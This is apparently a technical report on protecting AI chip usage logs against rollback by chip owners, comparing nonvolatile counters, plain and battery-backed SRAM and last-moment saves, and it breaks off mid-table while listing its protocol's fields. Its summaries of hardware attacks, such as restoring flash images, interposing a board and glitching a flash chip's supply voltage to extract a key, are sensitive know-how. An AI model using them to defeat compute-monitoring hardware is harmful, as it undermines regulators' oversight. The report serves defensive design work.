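# Battery-Backed Volatile Memory and Tamper Response for AI Chip Usage Logs

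## The problem: an owner who can restore an old usage log

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic that trains and runs neural networks. A usage log is a signed, ordered record of how much computing a chip has done. Several research groups have proposed that chips keep these logs themselves, so that a regulator or treaty partner could check how much computing a company or state has used. But the party being checked holds the log and could replace it with an older copy. Battery-backed volatile memory with tamper response is one way to prevent this. The chip keeps its keys and counters in memory that loses its contents without power, a battery powers that memory during ordinary outages, and sensors trigger erasure when someone breaks in. Banks have long used devices built this way to protect cryptographic keys.

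### Why a chip would log its own use

Lawmakers already use training compute as a rough proxy for an AI model's capabilities. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above a threshold. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed both, along with the UK's voluntary scheme, and found that all three rely on figures supplied by developers, with no independent technical check.

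The chip is an attractive place for such a check. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that data and algorithms can be copied freely, whereas a chip is a physical object that only a handful of companies can make. An Institute for Progress (IFP) essay compares the AI market to the used-car market before the odometer, when sellers had no way to prove how far a car had been driven. The comparison can be taken further than IFP took it, because restoring an old usage log resembles the classic odometer fraud of winding back the mileage.

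Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, want chips to support claims such as "this model took less than a given amount of computing to train", and the harder claim that nobody has ever trained a model above some limit on a given set of chips. Proving the second claim requires a complete usage log, because one missing stretch could hide a training run above the limit.

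Counting the operations is comparatively easy. Current AI chips already have performance counters for debugging. O'Gara and colleagues note that users can reset these counters, so a usage meter would have to prevent resets. The discussion below assumes that the meter counts correctly and covers what happens to the count afterwards.

### Four entries and a restored copy

Suppose a chip writes a log entry at the end of each job. The figures below are invented and are in units of 10^18 operations. A chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second would take about 19 hours to finish the third job.

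| Entry | Operations in this job | Running total | Link to the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | fixed starting value |
| 2 | 30 | 50 | hash of entry 1 |
| 3 | 70 | 120 | hash of entry 2 |
| 4 | 60 | 180 | hash of entry 3 |

A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and it changes completely if anyone alters the data. The fingerprint of entry $i$ is $h_i = H(i, c_i, h_{i-1})$, where $H$ is the hash function, $c_i$ is the count in the entry, and $h_{i-1}$ is the previous entry's fingerprint. The chip signs $h_i$ with the log key, a secret stored inside the chip. The log goes to ordinary storage and, from time to time, to the verifier, the outside party that checks it.

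This structure catches a good deal. If the owner changes the 30 in entry 2 to a 3, the signature on entry 2 fails, and the link stored in entry 3 no longer matches. Removing entry 2 altogether breaks the same link. The owner can do better by leaving every entry alone:

1. The chip writes entries 1 and 2, and the owner copies the whole storage device.
2. The chip runs the next two jobs and writes entries 3 and 4.
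3. The owner switches the chip off and puts the copy back.
4. The chip starts up, finds a log that ends at entry 2 with a total of 50, and carries on from there.

The restored log passes every signature and link check because the chip did produce it. But it is out of date and missing 130 of the 180 units. Restoring an old but genuine copy of stored state to remove later entries is called a rollback.

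Hash chains in general have this weakness. Every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a shortened log looks just like one that was always short. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening tool for genetic designs, acknowledges this about the tool's own audit log. Cryptographers call the deletion of the newest entries a truncation attack. One defense is to change the signing key as the log grows. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) presents Nitro, a logging system that relies partly on such key updates to defeat truncation. This works against an intruder who arrives late and never held the earlier keys, but it does much less against an owner who copied the storage after entry 2 was written, if the copy includes the key in use at that time, even if encrypted.

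Encryption alone does not stop an owner from restoring an old usage log. Many processors offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area that shields a program from the rest of the machine. A TEE can "seal" data, meaning encrypt it so that only the same program can read it back. Sealing proves that the data is intact but not that it is the latest version. *Chimera* (2026) describes this gap in systems where several computers must agree on a shared record.

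While the chip is running, it can hold $h_4$ in working memory and would detect that the storage suddenly ended at entry 2, but switching the chip off clears that memory. *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes online rollbacks, which happen while the machine is running, from offline rollbacks, in which the attacker crashes the machine first. After an offline rollback, the restarting program cannot distinguish the attack from an innocent crash. The paper gives the example of a program that allows ten password guesses and stores the count on disk. An attacker who keeps restoring the disk can make unlimited guesses.

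The verifier also keeps its own record of the log's earlier states. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* relies on such records, requiring whoever keeps a log to prove that its current state is consistent with what auditors saw before. A verifier that already holds $h_4$ will reject a log that stops at entry 2. But the verifier can check a log only against what has reached it, and the owner controls the network connection. If the last checkpoint (a signed summary that the verifier has received and acknowledged) covered entry 2, then entries 3 and 4 are exposed to rollback, and only something inside the chip can protect them.

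### How a monotonic counter exposes the copy

A monotonic counter is a stored number that can only increase, which lets a chip tell the newest state from older copies. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The system computes one hash of its whole state, reads the counter, and signs the hash and counter value together. When it later loads the state, it checks the signature, then checks that the signed counter value matches the hardware counter before trusting the data.

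In the example, the chip has raised its counter to 4 by the time entry 4 is complete. The restored copy has a valid signature over $h_2$ and the number 2, but the chip rejects it because the hardware counter is at 4. This protection depends entirely on the owner being unable to lower the counter.

O'Gara and colleagues warn designers about an adversary who times a power cut to fall between writing a log entry and raising the counter. If the chip raises the counter first, a cut can leave the counter at 5 and the log ending at entry 4. This looks exactly like a rollback, so an accidental outage locks the chip. If the chip writes the entry first, an owner who cuts the power before the counter rises can delete entry 5 while the counter still reads 4, and can do the same with the next job. One remedy is to store the record before the work starts. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) tests that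 rule in software that grants permissions to AI agents. The software allows no action until the record of it is safely stored. A chip could likewise log a block of computing before performing it, but it would overcount when a job dies halfway.

All this requires a counter that survives a power cut, and hardware that includes one is becoming less common. Early versions of Intel's SGX, an older TEE, had trusted counters. Burke and colleagues note that most newer TEEs, such as Intel TDX and AMD SEV, lack them, so system builders have to add a separate security chip or a counter service.

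### SRAM, flash and fuses

A chip designer has three familiar places to keep such a number. Static random-access memory (SRAM) holds each bit in a small loop of transistors that keeps its state only while it has power. It is fast, does not wear out in normal use, and is available in every logic process. Flash stores each bit as trapped electric charge and keeps it for years without power, but it is slow to write and wears out. At an assumed 100,000 rewrites, a flash cell lasts about ten weeks if the chip updates it every minute and eleven years if the chip updates it every hour. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest counting in SRAM and copying to flash once an hour or so, with a capacitor that holds enough energy for a last copy when the power fails. The third option is fuses. The chip permanently burns one for each increment, so an hourly count over five years would use up 43,800 of them,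 and O'Gara and colleagues think the method is practical only for rare events such as activating a license.

Flash would be the natural choice, but leading-edge chips rarely have it on the die because it needs different transistors from fast logic. Pushing charge through the insulator of a flash cell takes roughly ten volts, whereas the logic on an advanced process runs below one volt and has insulating layers far too thin to survive ten. Putting both on one die requires adding transistors with thicker insulation and extra manufacturing steps, and foundries largely stopped doing so at about the 28-nanometer generation. Newer rewritable memories based on magnetism or electrical resistance are available on somewhat more advanced processes, but these are still several generations behind the ones used for AI chips. Designers therefore put the flash in a separate chip on the circuit board, where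 the owner can reach the wires.

### What the adversary can do

The adversary in this report is the chip's owner, or someone with the owner's cooperation. They can open the chip, cut its power at any moment and for any length of time, and replace any part around it, including the storage, clock and network card. They cannot break the cryptography, so they cannot forge signatures without the key or find two inputs with the same hash. They could still try to steal the key by physical means, and the design has to prevent this.

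An owner with physical access to the chip is a much stronger attacker than cloud computing research usually assumes. Chu and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the hardware, and Burke and colleagues assume that users trust the processor while the attacker controls the software and storage around it. Results from that research therefore apply to the logic of rollback, but they do not show that a log is safe from an owner who physically tampers with the hardware.

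A memory design can make a missing stretch of log visible, but it cannot stop an owner from smashing the chip or refusing to report. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish covert adversaries, who need to escape notice, from overt ones, who do not care. A usage log is mainly a defense against the covert kind. Ansari similarly argues that even treaties between states should require evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than hardware that nobody can defeat. Logs on declared chips do not address the separate problem of chips the owner never declared.

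### Keeping the state only in powered memory

A hardware security module (HSM) is a sealed device that stores and uses cryptographic keys and resists physical attack. HSM makers have long had to assume that a thief might take the whole device to a laboratory. Many of their products keep the secrets in battery-powered SRAM and erase them when sensors detect an intrusion. Petrie and Aarne count four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, that hold the top rating under FIPS 140, the US government standard for such modules. Researchers have defeated an older IBM model, but Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of these four. They are unsure how well the four would resist an attack by a state.

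If a usage log's state exists only in powered memory, the owner has no old copy of it to restore. The entries can stay in ordinary storage, but the log key, the counter and the latest hash are kept only in SRAM inside the chip's protected boundary. The owner who copied the storage after entry 2 now fails when restoring that copy, because the SRAM still holds $h_4$ and the number 4. Cutting the main power first does not help, since the battery keeps the SRAM powered. Removing the battery as well erases the hash and counter, but it also erases the log key. The chip then cannot sign a continuation of any log, old or new, until it goes back to the verifier, which thereby learns that the chip lost its state.

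So the owner can still destroy the record of entries 3 and 4, and the only gain is that the destruction will be detected. This depends on the boundary around the SRAM. Someone who could read out its contents after entry 2 and write them back later would have an old copy to restore, so the battery is combined with intrusion sensors and fast erasure.

### Where proposals for AI chips stand

Published proposals describe most of the parts of a battery-backed usage log, but not a finished design for one. O'Gara and colleagues list, as research topics, memory that wipes itself when somebody tampers with it, enclosures that sense a breach, and backup power from batteries or capacitors. Petrie and colleagues describe a complete device, in which a small "guarantee processor" shares a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, and a break-in wipes the key that the guarantee processor uses to sign its claims.

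As of December 2026, no known accelerator ships with battery-backed, tamper-responsive state for a usage log. In April 2026 Ansari rated on-chip metering as "requires R&D", a grade for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes, and cited an estimate of 18 months to four years for development plus another four years for wide deployment. IFP has called for a three-year program of about $30 million to reach a mature prototype. At least one start-up, TamperSec, is working on enclosures for AI hardware, according to a job advertisement that Jonathan H posted for the company. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips announced in January 2026, encrypts the traffic on every internal link, according to VentureBeat. This protects data in transit from eavesdroppers but does not by itself stop an owner from restoring an old log.

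Some researchers prefer to monitor the chip from outside. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clipped a sensor around a chip's power cable and trained a model on the current drawn by permitted work. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of prohibited training that Kimpson had interleaved with declared work, with a median delay of three seconds and one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if the owner secretly trains a model while the reference recording is being made, the monitor can miss such training later.

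Political demand, at least in the United States, points toward tracking where chips are instead of how they are used. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and describes growing interest among policymakers in methods that show where a chip is. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was still negotiating in November 2026, also focuses on location. The committee version quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) would require exported chips to have some mechanism for detecting illegal diversion, a requirement that periodic inspections of the buyer's site would satisfy.

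## Choosing between a nonvolatile counter, a battery and plain volatile memory

After a power cut, a chip that keeps a usage log must either recognize the newest copy of the log or refuse to continue any copy. Four designs do this, and they differ in what happens to the log's latest hash and count while the main power is off.

A nonvolatile counter stores the count in memory that keeps its contents without power. For a leading-edge chip, this memory is usually a separate part on the circuit board, connected by wires that the owner can reach.

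With plain SRAM and no battery, the chip loses the hash, the count and the log key whenever the power goes off. At every start it has to resynchronize by proving its identity to the verifier and receiving a new epoch, a numbered period with its own log key.

Battery-backed SRAM keeps the same values through a power cut, so the chip resynchronizes only if the battery fails or the intrusion sensors trigger erasure.

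In the remaining design, the chip works in SRAM while running and, when power fails, uses the leftover energy to copy essential data into nonvolatile memory.

### Saving the state as the power fails

The last-moment save comes from research on PCs, where a small protected program must store its data on a disk that an attacker controls. *Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) uses the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many PCs. Writing to a TPM's nonvolatile memory took 34 to 82 milliseconds on the models tested, and the memory was expected to last about 100,000 writes. A program that saved its state once a second would wear it out in less than 28 hours.

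The TPM also has registers that return to zero at every restart. Software cannot write a value of its choice into one of these. It can only extend the register, which replaces the contents with a hash of the old contents and some new input. The faster version of Memoir splits its summary of the program's history into a part $n$ in nonvolatile memory and a part $p$ in a register. Each new request $r$ changes only the register:

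$$p' = H(p, H(s, r))$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $s$ is a secret known only to the protected program. At shutdown, a short routine writes $n' = H(n, p)$ to nonvolatile memory, and the restart sets $p$ to zero. This takes two nonvolatile writes per start, so at one start a day the memory would last more than 136 years.

An attacker can prevent the final write by cutting the power, so Memoir uses one more nonvolatile bit. The program sets the bit when it handles its first request after a start, and the shutdown routine clears it after saving. If the bit is set and the register is at zero when the program starts, a save is missing and the program stops. The secret $s$ blocks another attack, in which someone replays the same early requests to return the register to an earlier value.

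Memoir needs a warning before the power goes. Parno and colleagues proposed using an uninterruptible power supply, a battery unit between the machine and the wall socket, to provide it. They built and timed most of the system, but not the mechanism that would start the save automatically. For future TPMs, they suggested a simpler design that counts in RAM and uses a capacitor to power the final save. O'Gara and colleagues later proposed the same approach for usage meters.

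Strackx, Jacobs and Piessens (2014), in *ICE*, designed a system around such a capacitor, and Strackx (2014), in *Security Primitives for Protected-Module Architectures*, gives the full account. The registers are on the processor die. The capacitor and the nonvolatile memory behind it are outside, and the design allows for an owner who tampers with both. For a usage log, it would work as follows:

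1. At start-up, the chip chooses a random secret $g_0$ and records it in protected nonvolatile memory, such as a TPM.
2. For each log entry $i$, the chip computes $g_i = H(g_{i-1})$. It encrypts $g_i$ together with the state of the log, writes the result to ordinary storage, and only then puts $g_i$ in an on-die register.
3. When the supply fails, a small controller uses the capacitor's energy to copy the register to the outside memory. From then on, anyone may read $g_i$.
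4. At the next start, the chip decrypts the stored state and compares the value inside it with the one in the outside memory. It also checks that repeated hashing of $g_0$ leads to that value. If everything matches, the chip accepts the state and chooses a new $g_0$.

If the owner copied the storage after entry 2 and cuts the power after entry 4, the outside memory contains $g_4$. To pass off the old copy as current, the owner would have to replace $g_4$ with $g_2$. Hashing $g_4$ yields $g_5$ and $g_6$, but nobody can run the hash backward to $g_2$. Cutting the power early to learn $g_2$ doesn't help either, because the chip picks a new $g_0$ when it restarts.

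A power cut during step 2 leaves the newest entry in storage but the previous value in the register, so the owner can drop that one entry. The fix is again to log each block of computing before running it, so that the dropped entry covers only work that never ran.

Both systems assume that enough energy remains after a power cut for one last write. The write needs little energy. If the outside memory draws 10 milliamps at 3.3 volts for 82 milliseconds, the time taken by the slowest TPM that Parno and colleagues tested, it uses about 2.7 millijoules. A capacitor of capacitance $C$ that drains from 5 volts to 3.3 volts releases $\tfrac{1}{2}C(5^2 - 3.3^2)$, or about $7.1C$ joules, so roughly 380 microfarads would be enough. A capacitor of that size is an ordinary part about a centimeter across. But an accelerator that draws a kilowatt would use the same energy in 2.7 microseconds, so the save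 circuit needs its own supply, isolated from the rest of the chip.

The owner can remove the capacitor or unplug the backup supply. In ICE, the outside memory then lacks the right value, and in Memoir the extra bit is still set. Both systems still reject old states, but they cannot resume. This failure is permanent for a PC program if no outside party can help it recover. A chip with a usage log can recover through the verifier, so a failed save leaves it no worse off than if it had used plain SRAM.

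The save does not remove the need for protected nonvolatile memory. The secret $g_0$ has to survive the power cut, and the owner must not be able to read it or replace it with an older one. ICE keeps it in the TPM and assumes that nobody attacks the TPM physically, a large assumption when the adversary owns the machine. However, the chip writes to this memory only once per start instead of once per log entry, which makes fuses feasible. Counting weekly restarts would use 260 fuses in five years, compared with 43,800 for an hourly count. ICE would need to be adapted to use fuses this way, since it stores a full random value each time.

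The evidence for ICE's logic is stronger than the evidence for its hardware. Strackx and colleagues produced a machine-checked proof of its core for programs that take no outside input, and written proofs for the rest. Their prototype ran on an ordinary PC and used the battery-backed memory that holds the PC's clock settings in place of the special registers. It saved states almost five times as fast as a TPM could write. Strackx acknowledges that this version would not withstand a hardware attack, because that memory is an easy target.

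Two years later, *Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) went back to writing nonvolatile memory at every update, but flipped only one bit each time, the theoretical minimum. An ordinary binary count flips four bits when it goes from 7 to 8. A Gray code orders the numbers so that each step flips only one bit, and some Gray codes also spread the flips evenly over all the bits. With the flips spread evenly over 32 individually rewritable cells, each good for 100,000 rewrites, a once-a-minute count would last about six years instead of ten weeks. This does not help a chip that has no nonvolatile memory on its die.

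### What a battery adds

Plain SRAM is enough to prevent rollback, so a designer with no other goal can leave the battery out. Any power cut erases the log key, just as removing the battery would in a battery-backed chip, and the chip then cannot continue any copy of the log.

The cost is that every power cut becomes an event for the verifier to deal with. Imagine 10,000 chips that each lose power once a week. Without batteries, they resynchronize 520,000 times a year. With batteries, of which 1% fail each year, the figure falls to about 100. (Both rates are invented.)

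Each loss of state may hide some computing, because the verifier can check the entries that survive but cannot tell whether the last of them was the last one the chip wrote. The most a loss can hide is set by the checkpoint deadline, the longest time a chip may compute without an acknowledged checkpoint. If an owner deliberately caused 50 losses in a year to hide computing, nobody would notice them among 520,000 routine restarts, but they would stand out among 100 battery failures, and an inspector could visit every chip involved.

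A battery also protects secrets while the chip is unplugged. Without one, the device identity key, which the verifier uses to recognize a particular chip, has to be stored in fuses or something similar. An owner could then spend months in a laboratory extracting the key from the unpowered chip, with no sensors running to detect it. Anyone who has the key can imitate the chip in software and sign any log they like. With a battery, the sensors keep running and can erase the key when they detect tampering. But if the key exists only in battery-backed SRAM, it is also lost when the battery runs out, and the chip then needs another way to prove its identity.

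A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a partial alternative to a battery. It derives a key from tiny manufacturing variations in the chip, so the key is not stored as data. Strackx points out that a PUF can be read only while it has power, and argues that physical tampering destroys the variations. If that is true of the PUF used, plain SRAM comes closer to matching battery-backed SRAM, but the chip still cannot erase anything when someone opens it.

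None of the four designs recovers deleted entries. Chu and colleagues distinguish rollback detection from rollback resistance. A system with rollback detection never runs on old data, but it may have to stop, which turns the attack into a denial of service. A system with rollback resistance recovers the lost data, which requires another machine to hold a copy. For a usage log, the relevant copies are the verifier's checkpoints, which preserve the running total up to the last checkpoint received.

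The table compares the designs event by event. It assumes that the SRAM is on the die and that every chip has a checkpoint deadline.

| Event | Nonvolatile counter | Plain SRAM | Battery-backed SRAM | Last-moment save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean restart | Continues | Must resynchronize | Continues | Continues |
| Deliberate power cut | Continues, but a cut during an update can lock the chip or lose an entry | Must resynchronize; recent entries may be missing | Continues | Continues if the reserve energy lasts; otherwise must resynchronize |
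| Storage restored from a copy | Chip rejects the copy because the counter is ahead | Chip cannot continue the copy because the log key is gone | Chip rejects the copy because the SRAM holds a newer hash | Chip rejects the copy because the saved value does not match |
| External counter intercepted | Rollback possible if either end has a flaw; no risk if the counter is on the die | Does not apply | Does not apply | Tampering with the saved value only stops the chip; the record made at start-up is exposed if it is in a separate part |
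| Chip opened while unpowered | No response; stored keys exposed | No response; log key already gone, identity key exposed | Sensors trigger erasure | No response; stored keys exposed |
| Dead battery | Does not apply | Does not apply | State lost at the next power cut; no sensing while unplugged | Does not apply, though a worn-out capacitor causes failed saves |
| Verifier unreachable | Runs until the checkpoint deadline, even through restarts | Runs until the deadline, but cannot resume after a power cut | Runs until the deadline, even through restarts | Runs until the deadline, through restarts if each save succeeds |

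Only battery-backed SRAM responds when someone opens an unpowered chip. In most other rows, a good nonvolatile counter on the die would do as well or better, with no battery to replace. If the die has no such counter, the alternative to a battery is a counter in a separate part. PCs provide some evidence of how both options behave in practice.

### Intel's coin-cell counters

Intel has put a simple form of battery-backed counter into ordinary PCs. Its platforms include a security engine, a small processor that runs separately from the main one and stores its firmware and settings in external flash. The engine has a protected real-time clock, and Intel (2022) lists monotonic counters as one of the clock's two uses. *Behind the Scenes of Intel Security and Manageability Engine* (Hasarfaty and Moyal, 2019) describes the same arrangement. On many PCs, a coin cell on the circuit board powers the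 clock when the machine is unplugged.

The protection depends on the parts around the engine. According to Intel's *Monotonic Counters*, a guide for programmers whose small applications run on the engine, there are three cases:

| Storage | Coin cell | Protected against replay? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flash | Yes | Yes, but clearing the battery-backed settings resets the count to zero |
| Ordinary flash | No | No |
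| Storage with its own replay-protected block | Either | Yes |

The coin cell matters only where the storage has no replay protection of its own. Intel's guide is inconsistent about what happens when someone removes it. According to a warning near the top, protected counters in ordinary flash keep their value, but according to a table further down, they reset to zero.

If losing power only reset a usage log's counter to zero, the owner in the earlier example could pull the battery, let the chip write two new entries, and restore the old copy once the counter reached 2 again. Losing power therefore has to erase the log key along with the count.

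Intel's designers solved a similar problem for the clock. In *Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel Software Guard Extensions Platform Services*, Cen and Zhang describe a service that gave protected programs the time elapsed since an earlier reading. Each reading included an epoch value, which changed if the clock had been reset, for example by a battery replacement. If the epoch values of two readings differed, the program could not trust the interval between them. The service also offered counters. If the service found that the counter database had lost its protection, it created a new database and all existing counters disappeared, so Cen and Zhang told programmers to prepare for losing them. Intel has since withdrawn the service.

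Programs on the security engine can query what kind of replay protection they have. One possible result is `AR_WITH_MANY_FALSE_DETECTIONS`, and Intel's guide tells programmers to treat the counter as protected when they get it. The guide does not explain the name, which clearly suggests a mechanism that often reports replays that did not happen. One likely cause is that the engine cannot distinguish a flat or missing coin cell from an attack. A battery-backed usage log would have the same ambiguity, and the verifier would need other evidence to resolve each case.

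Intel also limits each application to 100 increments or resets, to reduce wear on the flash. The allowance renews after a power cycle or 24 hours after the last increment or reset. A usage log that incremented its counter every minute would use up the allowance in 100 minutes. The battery-backed clock does not remove this limit, because the engine still writes to flash at each increment. A design that kept the whole count in battery-backed SRAM would have no such limit.

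Some current processors already have enough battery-backed memory to hold a log key, a hash and a count. Intel's *Real Time Clock (RTC)* (2026), part of the datasheet for the Core Series 3, lists 256 bytes of battery-backed RAM. A 32-byte key, a 32-byte hash and an 8-byte count would take up 72 bytes. But this RAM is meant for system settings, and only two eight-byte ranges can be locked against reading and writing. A log key would need memory that the owner's software could never reach.

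### Nine PCs and a restored flash image

*Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026) tested how well PCs resist the kind of attack an owner could make on their stored state. Most modern PCs run the TPM as firmware inside the processor and keep its encrypted data in the flash chip on the circuit board. That data includes the number of wrong PIN guesses, which a successful rollback to an older copy would reset.

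Some flash chips contain a replay-protected monotonic counter to prevent this. The processor and the flash chip share a secret key, which the manufacturer sets once. The processor uses keys derived from this secret key to authenticate its commands to raise the counter. To read the counter, the processor sends a request with a random tag, and the flash chip returns the value and the tag with a code that only a holder of the key could compute. The processor can reject an old reply because it carries the wrong tag.

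In the basic test, Werling and colleagues copied a PC's flash contents, then started the PC and changed the TPM's state (for example, by entering a wrong PIN). They shut the PC down, wrote the old copy back and started it again to see what happened. They ran this test on nine machines dating from 2015 to 2025.

| Type of PC | Tested | Detected the old copy |
|---|---|---|
| Intel or AMD, flash chip with counters | 4 | 4 |
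| Intel, flash chip without counters | 3 | 3 |
| AMD, flash chip without counters | 2 | 0 |

The seven PCs that detected the old copy rejected it and started with an empty TPM. On Windows, the user then had to enter a disk recovery key and set up the PIN again. The two AMD desktops accepted the old copy, which reset the count of wrong guesses to its earlier value.

The three Intel machines without flash counters are the most relevant to a battery-backed log. Werling and colleagues think these machines relied on the security engine's own timer-based counter, but they inferred this from earlier research and the test results. None of the four test steps involved removing the coin cell, so the test does not show how these PCs would behave without it. The sample is also small, at nine machines, and the researchers were initially wrong about one of them. In the conference version of the paper,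 they believed an AMD laptop had no flash counters and concluded that AMD must have some other protection. They later found that the laptop's flash chip did have counters, tested three more desktops, and reversed the conclusion.

The PCs with counters in the flash chip passed the basic test but did worse against an attacker with access to the wiring. Werling and colleagues inserted a small board, built around a microcontroller that costs about $5, between the processor and the flash chip. They carried out complete attacks on two of the four PCs, and both succeeded.

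An AMD laptop's processor sent the command to increase the count but did not check that the count had gone up, so the board could block the command and report success. On an Intel laptop, the fault was in the flash chip, made by Winbond, the largest supplier of this kind of memory. Brief disturbances of the chip's supply voltage made it reveal an authentication key, which let the board forge any count. The Intel processor derived the same key at every start, so the attacker needed to extract it only once. With the AMD attack, finding a four-digit Windows PIN would take at most 40 hours instead of 69 days.

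The counters in flash chips from all three manufacturers in the study also returned to zero when incremented past their maximum. This took four to six weeks of constant increments and was of little use against a PC. But a counter that can wrap around is not strictly monotonic, so the specification for a usage-log counter should require it to stop at its maximum.

These are implementation errors, and they do not prove that a separate counter can never work. AMD could probably fix its error with a firmware update that reads the counter back after each increment, as Intel's processors already do. Winbond would have to change its silicon. As of November 2026, neither had committed to a fix. The standard behind these counters dates back to a 2013 Intel document, but the 2026 study was the first public security analysis of the counters in PCs on sale. If AI chips used a similar part, the security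 of their logs would depend on two companies having implemented the processor and the counter chip correctly, against an owner with years of access to the wires between them.

Werling and colleagues also object to the basic design of keeping the counter in the flash chip. Moving the TPM into the processor had taken its messages off the circuit board, but this design put a security-critical part of them back on it. They suggest that Intel return to its self-contained protection on PCs with vulnerable flash chips. For AI chips, this is a reason to keep the count on the die, which in practice means in SRAM, with or without a battery.

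A separate counter also makes repairs harder. During the study, a faulty supply voltage destroyed the flash chip on one laptop. Installing a new chip didn't help, because the processor would accept only the key it shared with the old one, and the manufacturer's only repair process was to replace the whole board. On an accelerator board worth tens of thousands of dollars, the maker would want a way to pair a new counter with the old processor. That procedure would need as much protection as the counter, since an owner who could trigger it at will could reset the count.

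## Restarting after power loss and accounting for the missing entries

A chip that has lost the contents of its powered memory can resynchronize with the verifier by exchanging five short messages. Accounting for the computing it did after its last checkpoint is harder, because the record of that work may be gone. An owner who wants to hide computing can cause such losses on purpose.

### What the powered memory holds

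The state takes up about 100 bytes. The sizes below suit a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second.

| Value | Bits | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Log key | 256 | Signs the entries of the current epoch |
| Latest hash | 256 | Fingerprint of the newest entry, which fixes all earlier ones |
| Entry counter | 64 | Number of the newest entry |
| Epoch number | 64 | Separates this stretch of the log from earlier ones |
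| Running total | 96 | Operations performed so far |
| Countdown | 64 | Computing still allowed before the next acknowledged checkpoint |
| All values | 800 | |

The log key must stay secret. The owner may read the other values but must have no way to change them.

The running total needs more than 64 bits, because at this speed a 64-bit count would overflow after about five hours. Petrie and Aarne set aside 96 bits for a similar count, which would last 2.5 million years.

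The countdown enforces the checkpoint deadline. It falls as the chip computes, and the chip halts when it reaches zero. Each acknowledged checkpoint resets it to its full value. A battery-backed design should store the countdown with the other protected values, because an owner could otherwise reset it by switching the main power off and on every nine minutes.

Clock cycles are a safer unit for the countdown than seconds. With a countdown in cycles, an owner who slows the clock gets more time but no more computing. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) uses cycles to meter offline licenses, which are signed permissions for a chip to do a set amount of computing.

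### Whether the identity key should survive

The device identity key could sit beside these values and take up another 256 bits, or the chip maker could burn it into fuses, which need no power.

If the key is stored in fuses, a chip that has lost all its other data can still prove its identity, and the verifier can readmit it remotely within seconds. However, the owner could extract the key while the chip is unpowered and use it to impersonate the chip.

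If the key is kept in powered memory, an attacker can't extract it from an unpowered chip. But once the key is gone, the verifier can't tell the chip's messages from those of an ordinary PC. Someone the verifier trusts then has to examine the chip in person, or the owner has to return it to the factory.

Ascom Hasler's *FIPS 140-1 Cryptographic Module Security Policy* (2001) describes a device built this way, the sealed part of a postage meter. Tampering erases the device's battery-backed memory, including the private key it uses to identify itself, and leaves the device inoperative. Nobody can open it to replace the battery or repair a fault. When a customer returns a device, the company either scraps it or puts it through manufacturing again, where it generates a new key pair and receives a new certificate.

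The amount of operating time lost this way depends on the battery. In the earlier hypothetical fleet of 10,000 chips, 1% of batteries fail each year, so 100 chips would go back to the factory annually. If each is away for three weeks, the operator loses 0.06% of its chip-days. Without batteries, the same fleet would lose keys 520,000 times a year, so keeping the identity key in powered memory makes no sense without a battery. Even with batteries, a cooling failure that trips every chip's temperature sensor could put the whole fleet out of service.

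Petrie and Aarne describe another option, which is to build a physical unclonable function (PUF) into the enclosure. The PUF derives the key from the electrical properties of a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall, so opening the enclosure corrupts the measurements and destroys the key. But deriving the key may take seconds, while active sensors can respond in about a millisecond. The key also passes through registers and wires when it is used, and an attacker with fine probes might read it there. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those wires without first destroying the source of the key.

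A chip could also have two identity keys. A key stored in fuses would let it restart remotely, and a key in battery-backed memory would show that its protection had not lapsed since the last inspection. After a battery failure, the chip could resume operating immediately, and the verifier would trust its log less until an inspector had examined the chip and replaced the lost key. This would avoid leaving chips idle, but an attacker could still extract the key stored in fuses.

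### The five messages

The exchange below assumes that the chip has an identity key that survives power loss, a random number generator and the verifier's public key. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes wiring such a public key permanently into the circuit so that nobody can misconfigure it later. The owner's network carries all the messages, so the owner can read, delay, repeat or drop any of them.

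1. **Request.** The chip sends its device number and a fresh random number, $N_c$.
2. **Challenge.** The verifier replies with its own fresh random number, $N_v$.
3. **Proof.** The chip generates a new log key and a matching public key for checking its signatures. It sends the public key, both random numbers and a hash of its firmware, and signs them all with the identity key.
4. **Admission.** The verifier checks the proof and closes the old epoch in its records. It sends back the last checkpoint it acknowledged, a new epoch number, a starting total and a checkpoint deadline. Its signature covers these values together with the device number, $N_c$ and the new public key.
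5. **Acknowledgment.** The chip checks the admission, loads the values and signs an opening entry with the new log key. The verifier stores this entry as the first checkpoint of the new epoch.

Generating the log key on the chip is safer than having the verifier create it and send it encrypted, because the secret never crosses the owner's network. Ascom Hasler's meters renew their keys in the field this way. The company tells the meter to generate a key pair, certifies the public key and then tells the meter to switch to the new pair.

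Each field stops a particular attack:

| Field | Attack it stops |
|---|---|
| Signature with the identity key | Software or another chip posing as this one |
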